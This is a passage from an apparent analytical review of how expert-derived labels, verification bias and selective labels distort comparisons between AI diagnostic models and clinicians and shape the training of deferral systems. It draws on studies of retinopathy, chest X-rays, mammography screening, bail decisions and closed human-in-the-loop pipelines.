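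After discussion, the graders rated 210 of 1,813 photographs as showing moderate or worse retinopathy. The majority of their first grades had already identified 185 of these, or 88.1%. Of the 25 that the discussion added, the majority had graded 22 as showing no retinopathy. The discussion also lowered 10 other photographs from moderate or worse to below moderate.

Krause and colleagues concluded that discussion gives a more rigorous reference than voting, and there is good reason to believe this about some of the changes. Dust on a camera lens can look like a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, but it appears in the same place in photo after photo, and a specialist who notices this can show the others. However, the same three people produced both sets of labels, and nobody checked the eyes by another method, so the 88.1% measures how often the specialists' first votes matched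 their final opinion.

Other changes came from agreeing on definitions. The specialists found that the standard grading scale didn't say exactly where moderate disease ends and severe disease begins, so they worked out boundaries that they later described as more precise than those used in everyday practice. A doctor who doesn't know the new boundaries can score lower despite applying the old ones correctly.

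*Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (Freeman, Hammel and colleagues, 2021) describes how teams deliberately create labelling conventions. It draws on interviews with 12 people who worked on medical AI at Google. One recalled a project in which half the labellers had read a question one way and half another, which made at least half the dataset useless. The teams now write detailed guidelines, try them on a small group and test new labellers on them. This is sensible, but some of the resulting agreement comes from everyone having learned the same rules. An expert scored against those labels needs the same instructions for the comparison to be fair.

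In Krause's study, panel members had less of an advantage than they would have had if the panel had voted. Two of the three members had first-round sensitivities of about 74.5%, slightly below the 74.9% to 76.4% of three ophthalmologists outside the panel, because the panel had overruled many of its members' first answers during discussion. The third member, who scored 82.1%, may have been more accurate than the others or just more persuasive.

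The choice of reference also changed which improvements to Google's software looked important. Krause and colleagues compared an older model, the same model with sharper images, and a new model with further changes. Measured against the specialists' majority vote, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.952 to 0.978 with sharper images and then to 0.986 with the new model. Measured against the consensus, it rose from 0.942 to 0.960 and then to 0.986. Sharper images accounted for most of the improvement under the majority vote but less than half under the consensus.

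### Adjudicating only the disagreements

Discussion takes a lot of specialists' time, so researchers look for ways to use less of it. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested the Google model on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme and compared it with the programme's graders, who were nurses, technicians and ophthalmologists. Specialists adjudicated mainly the images on which the model and the human grader disagreed about whether disease was moderate or worse. If the two agreed, their shared grade usually became the label.

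This is similar to discrepant analysis, and it hides mistakes that the graders and the model both make. To estimate how common these were, the researchers also sent the specialists 5% of the images on which the two agreed. For moderate or worse disease, the specialists confirmed the shared answer 96.2% of the time. Adjusting for these shared mistakes reduced the graders' sensitivity from 0.734 to 0.611 and the model's from 0.968 to 0.862.

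The model's lead barely changed, from 23 to 25 points. Both sides had missed the diseased eyes among the agreed images, so correcting those labels lowered both scores by similar amounts. A hospital that only wanted to know which was better would have reached the right conclusion without the correction. But if it wanted to know what share of patients with retinopathy the model would miss, it would have got about 3% without the correction instead of 14%.

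### Would a second panel agree?

The same Google group also used adjudication for chest X-rays. Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues (2019), in *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models*, tested models for four findings on 3,780 X-rays, each labelled by a panel of three radiologists. Four other radiologists read the same images for comparison, so the experts being scored had not set the labels. The models did about as well as these four radiologists.

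In *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, Steiner and Shetty (2019) explain that the panel members discussed their disagreements anonymously online so that nobody would defer to a senior colleague. After discussion, the panel often kept a finding that only one radiologist had noticed. Overall consensus rose from just over 41% after the first reading to almost 97% after adjudication, according to RSNA's *AI Improves Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2019).

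Panels discuss cases to reach consensus, so a rise in consensus is weak evidence that the labels became more accurate. A better test is whether a different panel would reach the same answer. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, gave 1,100 chest X-rays to two separate panels of three radiologists and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

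| Finding | Two individuals | Two majority votes | Two panels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lung tissue | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Voting improved agreement on all six findings, and discussion then clearly improved it on two. Fractures are easy to overlook but easy to recognise once someone points them out, and one panel ended up labelling every disputed fracture "present". Duggan and colleagues found that the two panels agreed just as well on fractures (0.75) without discussion if a fracture counted whenever any one radiologist had reported it. Under this rule, the most sensitive reader decides the label for each image. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the same rule reduced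 agreement to 0.43, lower than between two individual radiologists.

Whether a faint haze counts as fluid in the lung tissue depends on the reader's threshold. Discussion brought the panels closer to agreement here too, but they still disagreed often. In one case of a possible collapsed lung, one panel decided it was present and the other decided it wasn't. Anyone who saw only one panel's label would have taken it for a firm consensus.

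Who sat on the panel also affected how much disease it found. After discussion, the second panel reported more positive cases than the first for every finding except fractures. A cautious expert would therefore score better against the first panel, and a more sensitive one against the second. With only one panel, the hospital couldn't have known that the expert's score depended on which panel it hired. Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to show which panel was closer to the truth.

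### When experts see the answer afterwards

Adjudication can also happen after scoring. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. One specialist wrote each question and its answer, and others who had or were studying for a PhD in the same field tried to answer it. They chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. They then saw that answer with an explanation. Rein and colleagues put the experts' accuracy at 74% after discounting clear mistakes the experts recognised in hindsight.

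For a deferral system, 65% is the better estimate if the writers' answers are correct, because an expert who receives a deferred question won't see the writer's answer. The 74% is more useful as evidence about the questions. When an expert reads the explanation and rejects their own answer, there is some reason to trust the writer's, but less than a second independent answer would give, since a good explanation can persuade someone of a wrong answer. The remaining mismatches may include wrong answers by the writers as well as questions the experts couldn't solve.

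The correction can also change whether a model outperforms the experts. A model that chose the writer's answer 70% of the time would beat the experts' uncorrected score of 65% but lose to their corrected score of 74%, even though the model's own score had not been corrected for slips.

Reviewing disagreements can reveal errors in the label as well as in the expert's answer. In Krause's study, a retina specialist reviewed all 193 photographs on which the panel's consensus differed from the majority vote of the outside ophthalmologists. The specialist attributed 74 of these differences to a missed lesion. In eight of those, the panel had given the milder grade, which suggests that the panel had missed it.

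### Expert labels for AI judges

Developers now use similar procedures to label the output of AI systems. An AI judge is a model that grades other models' answers, and its developers need expert grades to check it against. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisation Forum AI makes these "gold" sets of grades for answers about the news.

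The team starts by interviewing senior experts about example model answers, and a small internal group turns the interviews into written standards. Two other experts then apply the standards separately to each answer. A senior expert settles ordinary disagreements. If a disagreement seems to be one that reasonable people could have, it goes to a larger group, which votes if it can't reach a consensus. The team also rewrites a standard when experts repeatedly disagree about it, so the experts influence the standards as well as the individual labels.

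The two experts agreed with an alpha of 0.72 on whether answers were politically neutral, above the team's target of 0.67, and with an alpha of 0.65 on which way the non-neutral answers leaned. The finished AI judge matched 86% of the final neutrality labels.

These standards include choices that another panel might not make. For example, a model that refuses a request to argue for one side fails the neutrality test. Someone who considers refusing neutral would lose points for that judgment, however carefully they read the answer. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus isn't objective truth and that they don't know whether an equally qualified panel would produce different labels.

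The same problem affects the comparison with AI judges that hadn't received the standards. On identifying bad sources, the judge with the standards reached a kappa of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), while two coding agents that had to invent their own scales reached 0.03 and 0.30. This is good evidence that the standards convey what the experts want. But "bad" here includes any commercial or informal source, and an agent could judge reliability well without guessing that definition.

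Suppose a developer wanted a deferral system to decide whether the AI judge or one of the two experts should check an answer for neutrality. With this mix of answers, an alpha of 0.72 means the experts agreed on roughly 87% of them. They would therefore average about 93% accuracy against labels they had helped to write. The AI judge would appear 7 points worse than the experts, even if it applied the standards just as well.

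## When tests and outcomes from outside the panel are available

Huh and colleagues could measure how far expert labels distorted their comparison because they also had pathology reports and CT scans. Independent references like these are uncommon. Alkhattab and Bokhary audited 44 studies of AI for dental infection in October 2026 and found an independent reference in only eight. Of the other 36, 33 relied on readers of the same image, two combined a reading of the image with other information, and one had labels whose source was impossible to determine.

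Dentistry should be one of the easier fields for getting an independent reference, because cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan, shows much of what an ordinary X-ray misses. Of the 44 studies, 33 gave the model ordinary X-rays, but only five of those checked the labels against cone-beam CT. One used tissue, and two used the results of treatment years later. In the other 11 studies, the model's input was itself a 3D scan, and the labels always came at least partly from that same scan. Alkhattab and Bokhary acknowledge that the 44 studies are not a representative sample of the field.

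An independent reference can also be wrong. In the cadaver study, 3D scans missed 11% of the confirmed lesions. And a dark area on a scan isn't always an infection. One group of researchers examined 1,611 lesions around tooth roots over 20 years and found that 90 were not infections.

### What a reported 90% could mean

Alkhattab and Bokhary's calculation of how much disease a copying model would catch uses this formula:

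true sensitivity = Se(AI) × Se(H) + (1 − Sp(AI)) × (1 − Se(H)).

Se(AI) and Sp(AI) are the model's sensitivity and specificity against the readers' labels, and Se(H) is the share of the disease that the readers catch. The first product is the share of diseased teeth that both the readers and the model flagged. The second is the share that the model flagged but the readers missed, assuming the model flags these teeth only as often as others the readers left unmarked. For their example model, with a reported sensitivity of 0.90, the result is 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or about 0.26. If the readers catch 55% of the disease instead of 27%, as in a study that compared X-rays with 3D scans in living patients, the result is 0.50.

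They call this a scenario because nobody knows whether any real model behaves this way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 teeth are diseased, and the readers mark 27 of these and no healthy ones. The model flags about 24 of the 27, plus about 19 (2%) of the other 973 teeth. If those 19 are all healthy, the model has found 24% of the diseased teeth. If they are all diseased teeth the readers missed, it has found 44%. The reported sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, so the true sensitivity can't be calculated from them.

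A model could plausibly find some of the disease that readers miss. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a study in which measurements of X-ray texture distinguished healthy areas from areas where disease was visible only on the 3D scan. A model trained to reproduce readers' labels learns to ignore that information.

The commercial platform scored 92.3% against readers and 47.9% against 3D scans, so the choice of label might make a large difference, but the two studies also differ in other ways. The first used only 20 X-rays covering 60 teeth, and one of its two readers was a trainee. The second used 334 X-rays covering 339 teeth, all taken before treatment. If the lesions in the second study were smaller, the software would have scored lower there even with the same kind of label.

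The second study also allows a comparison without this problem. On the same teeth and against the same scans, clinicians reached 65.3%, about 17 points more than the software. A deferral system needs this kind of comparison, along with the false alarms on each side. The first evaluation could not have made it fairly for the two people who wrote its labels.

### When only flagged patients have a biopsy

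A biopsy provides information that neither the radiologist nor the model had. But the radiologist often decides who gets one, and everyone else then appears healthy in the hospital's records. The resulting distortion is called verification bias.

Suppose 100 patients have cancer. The radiologist flags 80 of them, and only patients the radiologist flags get a biopsy. The model flags 70 of those 80 and 15 of the 20 that the radiologist missed. The radiologist's true sensitivity is 80% and the model's is 85%. But the records contain only the 80 cancers the radiologist found, so the radiologist's recorded sensitivity is 100% and the model's is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. The 15 cancers that only the model found are recorded as false alarms.

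| Who is checked for cancer | Known cancers | Radiologist's sensitivity | Model's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| Patients the radiologist flags | 80 | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| The same patients, plus follow-up that finds 16 of the other 20 cancers | 96 | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| Patients whom either the radiologist or the model flags | 95 | 84.2% | 89.5% |

A radiologist who found only ten of the cancers would also have a recorded sensitivity of 100%. This would be true even if the pathologist were right about every biopsy, because the cancers the radiologist misses aren't counted.

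This misleads a deferral system most on the 20 missed cancers, which are labelled "no cancer". The radiologist matches that label on all 20 and the model on five. If these cancers have a recognisable appearance, the system learns to send similar images to the radiologist, who will miss the cancers in them.

Follow-up helps because some missed cancers cause symptoms or show up at the next screening. The third row shows the result if follow-up finds 16 of the 20 and the model had flagged 12 of those. The model is then correctly ahead, but by about two points instead of five. If the model had flagged three quarters of the cancers found in follow-up, follow-up would need to find about 14 of the 20 for the ranking to be correct.

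The cancers that follow-up finds may also be unusual. Fast-growing tumours are more likely to cause symptoms within a few years, so a model that is good at spotting slow-growing ones gets less credit. At the next screening, the same radiologist may overlook the same tumour. Long follow-up also picks up cancers that began after the image was taken, which count as misses for both the radiologist and the model. Ten of these would lower the two true sensitivities to 72.7% and 77.3% without changing which is higher.

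A hospital that can plan ahead would do better to check every patient whom either the radiologist or the model flags. Five cancers that both missed would remain unknown, so both sensitivities would look too high. But they would have the same denominator, so their ratio, 80 to 85, would be correct however many cancers both missed.

The hospital could estimate what both missed by giving a random sample of the remaining patients a further scan and weighting the results accordingly. Alkhattab and Bokhary recommend such partial checking when scanning every patient is impractical, but it works poorly for rare diseases. If 20 cancers remained among the unchecked patients, a 10% sample would include two on average and have a 12% chance of including none.

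### Bail and loans

Courts have the same problem when they decide who stays in jail before trial. A court learns whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge releases them, so nobody learns what the jailed defendants would have done. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

In lending, both the bank and the applicant affect which outcomes exist. A bank observes repayment only on loans it makes, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that applicants decide whether to accept the terms, probably using private information about their own finances.

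When experts act on information that isn't in the record, the missing outcomes are hard to guess from the recorded ones. Suppose two defendants look equally risky on paper, but the judge releases only the one whose employer comes to court and promises to drive him to the hearing. A model trained on released defendants will predict that people with such a file usually return, and will underestimate the risk for the one in jail. A radiologist who orders a biopsy because of something the patient mentioned creates the same problem in a hospital's records.

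Lakkaraju and colleagues' answer, which they call contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge 80 of 100. Of the lenient judge's 90, jailing the ten with the highest risk according to the model would leave 80 people whose outcomes are all known. If 12 of them failed to return, compared with 15 of the strict judge's 80, the model's selection was better than the strict judge's at the same release rate.

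This works only if the two judges had similar defendants, which random or near-random assignment of cases makes likely. It also can't test the model on the ten people even the lenient judge jailed. A hospital could try the same thing with its most cautious radiologist, whose patients have the most biopsies, by having the model flag fewer of those patients.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, among other methods, to estimate what an algorithm could achieve. In their simulations, crime could fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jailing rate could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Judges may also care about things the algorithm wasn't predicting, so the researchers checked violent crime separately and found that it fell too. These are all estimates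 for a policy that no court was following.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when the decision-maker knows things that aren't in the records, the data may narrow an algorithm's performance only to a range. To get a single figure, we must assume that among cases with identical records, whether the outcome is known is unrelated to what the outcome is, and that every kind of case has some chance of a known outcome. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) says the underlying difficulty is that a new system has to be evaluated with data collected under the decisions it is supposed to improve.

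### Filling the gaps with expert agreement

The second assumption fails when experts all make the same decision. If no doctor ever orders a test for a certain kind of patient, there are no results to extrapolate from, however many patients the hospital has. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) proposed using this agreement as information, by assuming that the outcome would have been negative for any kind of case that experts consistently turn down.

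De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, developed this into a method for records in which only one expert saw each case. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions and select the cases where it predicts a decision with a probability of at least 95%. High confidence might come from a single expert who handled all cases of one type, so they also calculate how much each prediction would shift if one expert's cases counted slightly more. They drop cases whose predictions depend on one or two experts. They then use the experts' decision as the label for the remaining selected cases and the recorded outcome for all other cases.

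They also describe a deferral version, which sends the consistent cases to the experts and trains the model on the rest. Unlike the deferral rule in the first section, this version doesn't depend on whether the expert is more accurate than the model. It would do little to help a hospital with too few radiologists, since it uses their time on cases where a program can already predict their answer.

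The method assumes that experts are right when they agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that records of decisions can't test this assumption, so they tested it in simulations where they set the correct answers. They used vital signs from real emergency-room patients and simulated 20 triage experts. Patients needed priority if they would be hospitalised, were in severe pain or were over 65, but the only recorded outcome was hospitalisation. The experts knew that pain and age mattered. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for identifying patients who needed priority.

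| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes | Trained on experts' decisions | Trained on combined labels | Deferral method of Madras and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate on most patients, guessing on the rest | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 | 0.767 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.774 |
| All turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
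| All turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 | 0.774 |

Combining the labels helped when the experts knew something that the outcome didn't capture. It still worked when all 20 experts shared a strong bias, as long as they made enough exceptions to keep the predicted probability below 95%. When they made no exceptions, the method reproduced their bias and did far worse than a model trained on outcomes alone. The performance of the deferral method, which learned from the recorded outcomes when to trust the experts, hardly changed.

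The blind spot in the earlier X-ray examples is of this last kind, because every expert gives the wrong answer every time. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking, as a warning sign, whether the combined labels change how often the model selects one group of people rather than another. In the simulations, the gap between women and men moved by 59 percentage points in the failed case and by 10 to 21 points in the other biased cases. This check only works for groups that someone has thought to compare, so it wouldn't detect that radiologists overlook fluid in an unusual place.

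### Deferral scored against biopsies and sputum tests

Researchers at Google and their collaborators have tested a deferral system, CoDoC, against references that don't come from reading the image. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic model and takes only that model's confidence score as input, written z in the formula below.

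The system has to decide when a clinician should overrule the model. Suppose z is high enough for the model to call the image cancer. Asking a clinician changes the answer only if the clinician clears the patient, which is good if the patient is healthy and bad if she has cancer. If the hospital gives sensitivity a weight of λ and specificity a weight of 1 − λ, deferring is better when

(1 − λ) × P(z, clinician clears | no cancer) > λ × P(z, clinician clears | cancer).

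When the model clears the image, the same reasoning applies to patients the clinician would flag. CoDoC estimates these probabilities from past cases and smooths them, because there may be only a few dozen cancers to learn from. Verification bias skews this comparison. If the model flags a cancer, but the clinician clears it and nobody does a biopsy, the case moves from the right-hand side to the left, which makes deferring look better.

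Dvijotham and colleagues used three kinds of reference, which differ in how much they depend on the clinicians. The table shows sensitivity and specificity as percentages, with one CoDoC setting per dataset.

| Images | Reference | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, two readers and arbitration | Biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
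| US mammograms, one reader | Positive biopsy within 120 days | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Chest X-rays in Bangladesh, third of five AI products | Sputum test for everyone | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |

The British test set covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. British women are invited for screening every three years, so 39 months is long enough to include the next round. CoDoC matched the sensitivity of two readers, raised fewer false alarms, and reduced human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues put the drop in false alarms at 25%, although it works out to about 20% from the rounded specificities in the table.

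The American reference is much closer to the worked example. Of 14,148 examinations in the training and test sets, 13,780 came from women who had no biopsy, and 61 had a confirmed cancer. The radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% corresponds to 29 of 30 cancers in the test set. A single British reader, scored with 39 months of follow-up, had a sensitivity of 62.7%. The countries differ in how they screen and whom they recall, but we would expect a gap in this direction if many of the cancers the American radiologists missed never entered the records.

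CoDoC's improvement over the American radiologists is more believable than the radiologists' measured sensitivity. The improvement came from cancelling some of the radiologists' recalls, and hospitals examine recalled women further. The model's specificity of 70.0% is less certain, because some of the cases counted as false alarms may have been cancers.

The Bangladeshi data have almost no verification bias, because radiologists did not choose who had the sputum test. All 23,954 people in the analysis, who came to three screening centres in Dhaka, had both a chest X-ray and Xpert, which tests sputum for tuberculosis bacteria. Xpert misses some infections, but not simply because they are hard for radiologists to see on an X-ray.

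With this reference, deferral raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the five commercial AI products, but gave no clear improvement for the two strongest. Dvijotham and colleagues then trained the deferral system on the test answers to find the best result that any rule based on the confidence score could achieve, and it still gained almost nothing. A hospital that had scored these products against radiologists' readings instead could easily have concluded that it needed the radiologists.

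All of these results are simulations on old records, in which no patient's care depended on the system.

### Trials in breast screening

Prospective studies can check patients flagged by either the software or the radiologists. The German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues did some of this in ordinary practice. Among the 463,094 women screened, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.7 without it, and their recall rate was slightly lower with it. The software's alarms, which prompted radiologists to look again at mammograms they had read as normal, led to 204 cancer diagnoses. In the old records, many of those women would have counted as false alarms for the software.

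Researchers can compare the cancers found per 1,000 women in two groups without knowing how many were missed, provided the groups had similar rates of cancer. In Germany the radiologists chose when to use the software, so researchers there had to adjust for differences between the groups.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to two groups. In one group, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without the software. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, often because the woman has noticed a symptom.

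The results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is strong evidence that the hospitals could safely use fewer readings. It is weaker evidence on whether cases can be left to a model, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

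### Asking the patient

Outside evidence sometimes shows that experts' labels leave something out. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale that dates from 1957. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade, and one explanation was that something outside the knee, such as stress, caused the extra pain.

In 2021 Pierson, Cutler and colleagues trained a neural network on knee X-rays to predict patients' reported pain rather than radiologists' grades. The grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the grades didn't capture, and training a network to reproduce the grades would not have optimized it to detect that information.

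A radiologist who applied the scale perfectly would score 100% against the grades, and Pierson's network would look inaccurate, but the network would do better if both were scored against reported pain. Reported pain isn't always the better label, because it depends on more than the state of the joint, and a surgeon may need to know about bone damage that doesn't hurt yet. But if the hospital is deciding whose pain to treat, the grade is the wrong label for choosing between the network and the radiologist.

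### Outcomes that miss the target or change with treatment

An outcome can be independent of the experts and still be a poor measure of what they are trying to judge. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 46,544 calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The call workers decide which reports to investigate, aiming to find children at risk. The county's model predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, but many children at risk stay with their families, who get other help.

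The researchers therefore also looked at whether the investigator found the report justified and whether the family was offered services. A model trained on the call workers' decisions was much better at identifying these cases than one trained on removals, but much worse at predicting removals. Combining the two kinds of label improved results on services and justified reports while keeping most of the accuracy on removals. The deferral method of Madras and colleagues predicted removals about as well but did significantly worse on the other two measures, because it scored the call workers only on whether they had predicted a removal.

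These extra measures also depend partly on the experts. Investigators and agency staff decide whether a report is justified and what help to offer, and all three outcomes exist only for calls that a worker chose to investigate.

The visit can also change the outcome. Suppose a call worker recognises that a child is in danger and sends an investigator, and the family gets help that makes the home safe. The child stays, so the record shows no removal. This makes the worker look too cautious and a model that rated the child as low-risk look right.

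Caruana and colleagues (2015) described hospital records in which pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because doctors knew asthma put them in danger and treated them more intensively. A model trained on the outcomes in these records predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. A deferral system scored on the same records would have relied on that model for these patients instead of deferring to a doctor, even though they most needed one.

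Treatment decisions can also make an expert's prediction come true. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention doctors who withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to do badly. Suppose a doctor predicts that ten comatose patients won't recover and stops treating them, and all ten die, although two would have recovered with more time. The doctor's predictions match the outcome in all ten cases. A model that correctly predicted that those two could recover would be marked wrong on both. Nobody disputes the deaths, but they can't show what continued treatment would have done. Records from doctors who treat similar patients for longer might, just as a lenient judge's releases show what some of the people jailed by a stricter judge would have done if released.

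## Training a deferral system when experts supply the labels

A hospital without biopsy or follow-up results may train its deferral system on readings by the same radiologist who will receive the deferred X-rays. The recorded label R then equals the radiologist's reading H on every record, so the training data count none of the readings as mistakes. If deferring carries no penalty, no policy can score better than deferring every case.

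If asking carries a penalty c, deferring costs c, and keeping the model's answer costs the chance that it differs from the radiologist's. The system therefore defers whenever

P(M = H | x) < 1 − c.

This is the old rule for an abstaining model, except that the model's confidence is now in its prediction of what the radiologist would say. The rule no longer depends on the true state T. The system predicts when the model and the radiologist will disagree, which does not reliably indicate when either is wrong.

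Suppose c is 0.05, and the radiologist guesses at random on badly blurred X-rays. No model can match those guesses more than half the time, so the system sends all of these X-rays to the radiologist, who does no better than chance. But if the model has learned one of the radiologist's blind spots from the readings, it agrees with the radiologist on those cases, so the system leaves them to the model.

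The system's true accuracy can't exceed the radiologist's by more than 5 points, because its answers match the radiologist's on every deferred case and on at least 95% of each kind of case it keeps. If the radiologist is right 80% of the time, a model that is right 99% of the time with independent errors would match only 79% of the radiologist's labels, so the system would defer every case and be right 80% of the time.

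The labels may instead be the radiologist's own earlier readings, with the radiologist reading each deferred case again. A radiologist who repeats 90% of their earlier answers then scores 90%, however many of those answers are wrong.

### The closed pipeline

*Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) introduced the term "closed deferral pipeline" for a system that gets its training labels from the same people who will receive the deferred cases. Their example is a company that wants to automate part of its hiring. The job is too specific for any existing dataset, so the company asks a few employees to judge the first applicants, trains a classifier on their decisions, and sends the same employees the applicants the classifier is unsure about.

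For each case, the deferral rule gives a weight to every expert and to the classifier, and the weights add up to one. The system uses them as probabilities when it picks one decision-maker or a small committee. If the true label is known, training changes the weights as follows:

new weight = old weight + reward, if the answer matches the label;

new weight = old weight − penalty, if it doesn't.

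A closed pipeline has no true label. Keswani and colleagues show that earlier methods for training deferral instead use the pipeline's own final answer, such as the committee's majority vote. Experts then gain weight by agreeing with that answer.

They prove that this can preserve a bias. Suppose more than half of the experts, a share α, are always right about applicants from one group but guess about the other. The remaining experts have the opposite bias. If the system starts by picking one expert at random, its accuracy is (1 + α)/2 for the favoured group and 1 − α/2 for the other, a gap of α − 0.5. With α = 0.75, the accuracies are 87.5% and 62.5%.

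Training doesn't close the gap, because the chosen expert's answer becomes the label, so that expert is always rewarded, right or wrong, and the other experts' weights fall. Suppose there are four experts, three of whom guess about the disadvantaged group, and each starts with a weight of 0.25. After one choice, the chosen expert's weight rises to 0.31 and the others' fall to 0.23. The system's accuracy for this group rises to 65.5% if it chose the reliable expert and falls to 61.5% if it chose a guesser. The second outcome is three times as likely, so the average accuracy stays at its initial 62.5%.

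The proof covers one step from equal weights. In later steps, the average weights across training runs still don't change, but the weights in a single run drift. The expert with a weight of 0.31 is now more likely to be chosen and gains 0.0048 on average at the next step, while each of the others loses 0.0016. Chance in the first few hiring decisions can therefore create a lasting preference for one employee.

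A majority vote can break this pattern if the experts guess independently. Suppose five experts judge every applicant, and for the disadvantaged group, two are always right and three guess. The majority is wrong only when all three guess wrong, so the label is right 87.5% of the time. The reliable experts match the label 87.5% of the time and the guessers 62.5%, so training moves weight towards the reliable ones. But if the three share a prejudice and always give the same answer, their answer is always the label, and the two reliable experts match it only half the time.

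### Starting with the right experts

Keswani and colleagues propose starting with unequal weights, based on what the company already knows about its people. For example, it might know that an employee's field matches the job, or that a moderator writes in the same dialect as the post under review. One version of the method sets the starting weights this way and then trains as before. Another blends these prior weights with the learned ones and relies on the prior less as cases accumulate.

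Suppose the company in the hiring example, with α = 0.75, gives each biased expert a fifth of the weight of an unbiased one. Accuracy for the disadvantaged group then starts at 81% instead of 62.5%, and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 16.

Training can also discover a good expert whom the prior undervalued. The proof assumes that this expert is never wrong on the cases in question, and that accurate experts together hold more than half of the starting weight. The undervalued expert must also start with a minimum weight. For 40 experts, a classifier and committees of five, the formula gives a minimum of about 1.25% of the total, roughly half of an equal share.

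The company has to get that first judgement right without the pipeline's help. If most of the weight starts with employees who share a prejudice, the updates will reinforce it. Keswani and colleagues suggest that an organisation could hand-label a small set of posts and check which experts get them right. This is a sensible precaution, but the pipeline is then no longer closed, because it uses labels from outside.

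One test of the method used artificial points coloured orange or blue. One simulated expert was always right about orange points but right about only 20% of blue ones, and the other was the reverse. The classifier could learn the orange points from their positions but not the blue ones. With a weak prior that gave the suitable expert a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4, one run reached an accuracy of 0.92. With equal weights, the accuracy was 0.60, the average of the two experts' accuracies. The version that gradually reduced the prior's influence reached about 0.75 at best.

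The other test used 25,000 Twitter posts labelled as offensive or not, and 40 simulated moderators. Thirty were better at judging posts in standard English, and ten at judging posts in African-American English. Each was 30 points less accurate on the less familiar dialect. When the prior identified only two suitable moderators for each dialect, the two versions of the method reached accuracies of 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.79 for a random committee of five. The first gain is half the standard deviation between runs (0.06), and the second is slightly larger than its own (0.03).

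The results for the two dialects look reversed. Three quarters of the moderators were worse at African-American English, so a random committee should have been right on about 66% of those posts and 88% of the others. The reported figures are 87% for African-American English and 66% for the rest. These are so close to the expected figures in reverse that the group names were probably swapped somewhere. A swap wouldn't affect the overall accuracies, but it would change which group the method helped most.

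In both tests, the researchers used the known labels to generate the experts' answers and to score the final system, but never directly in training. The moderators' errors were random within each dialect, so a vote could cancel many of them, but real moderators who don't know a dialect would probably misread the same expressions. Keswani and colleagues wanted a test with real people, but found no public dataset that recorded enough about individual annotators.

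### Making a consensus label

A group of researchers based mainly at the University of Surrey took a different approach, which is to clean up the experts' labels before training the deferral rule. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans*, introduced a system called LECOMH that works in three steps:

1. For each image, pick one of the experts' labels at random, and train a classifier on these with methods designed to tolerate wrong labels.
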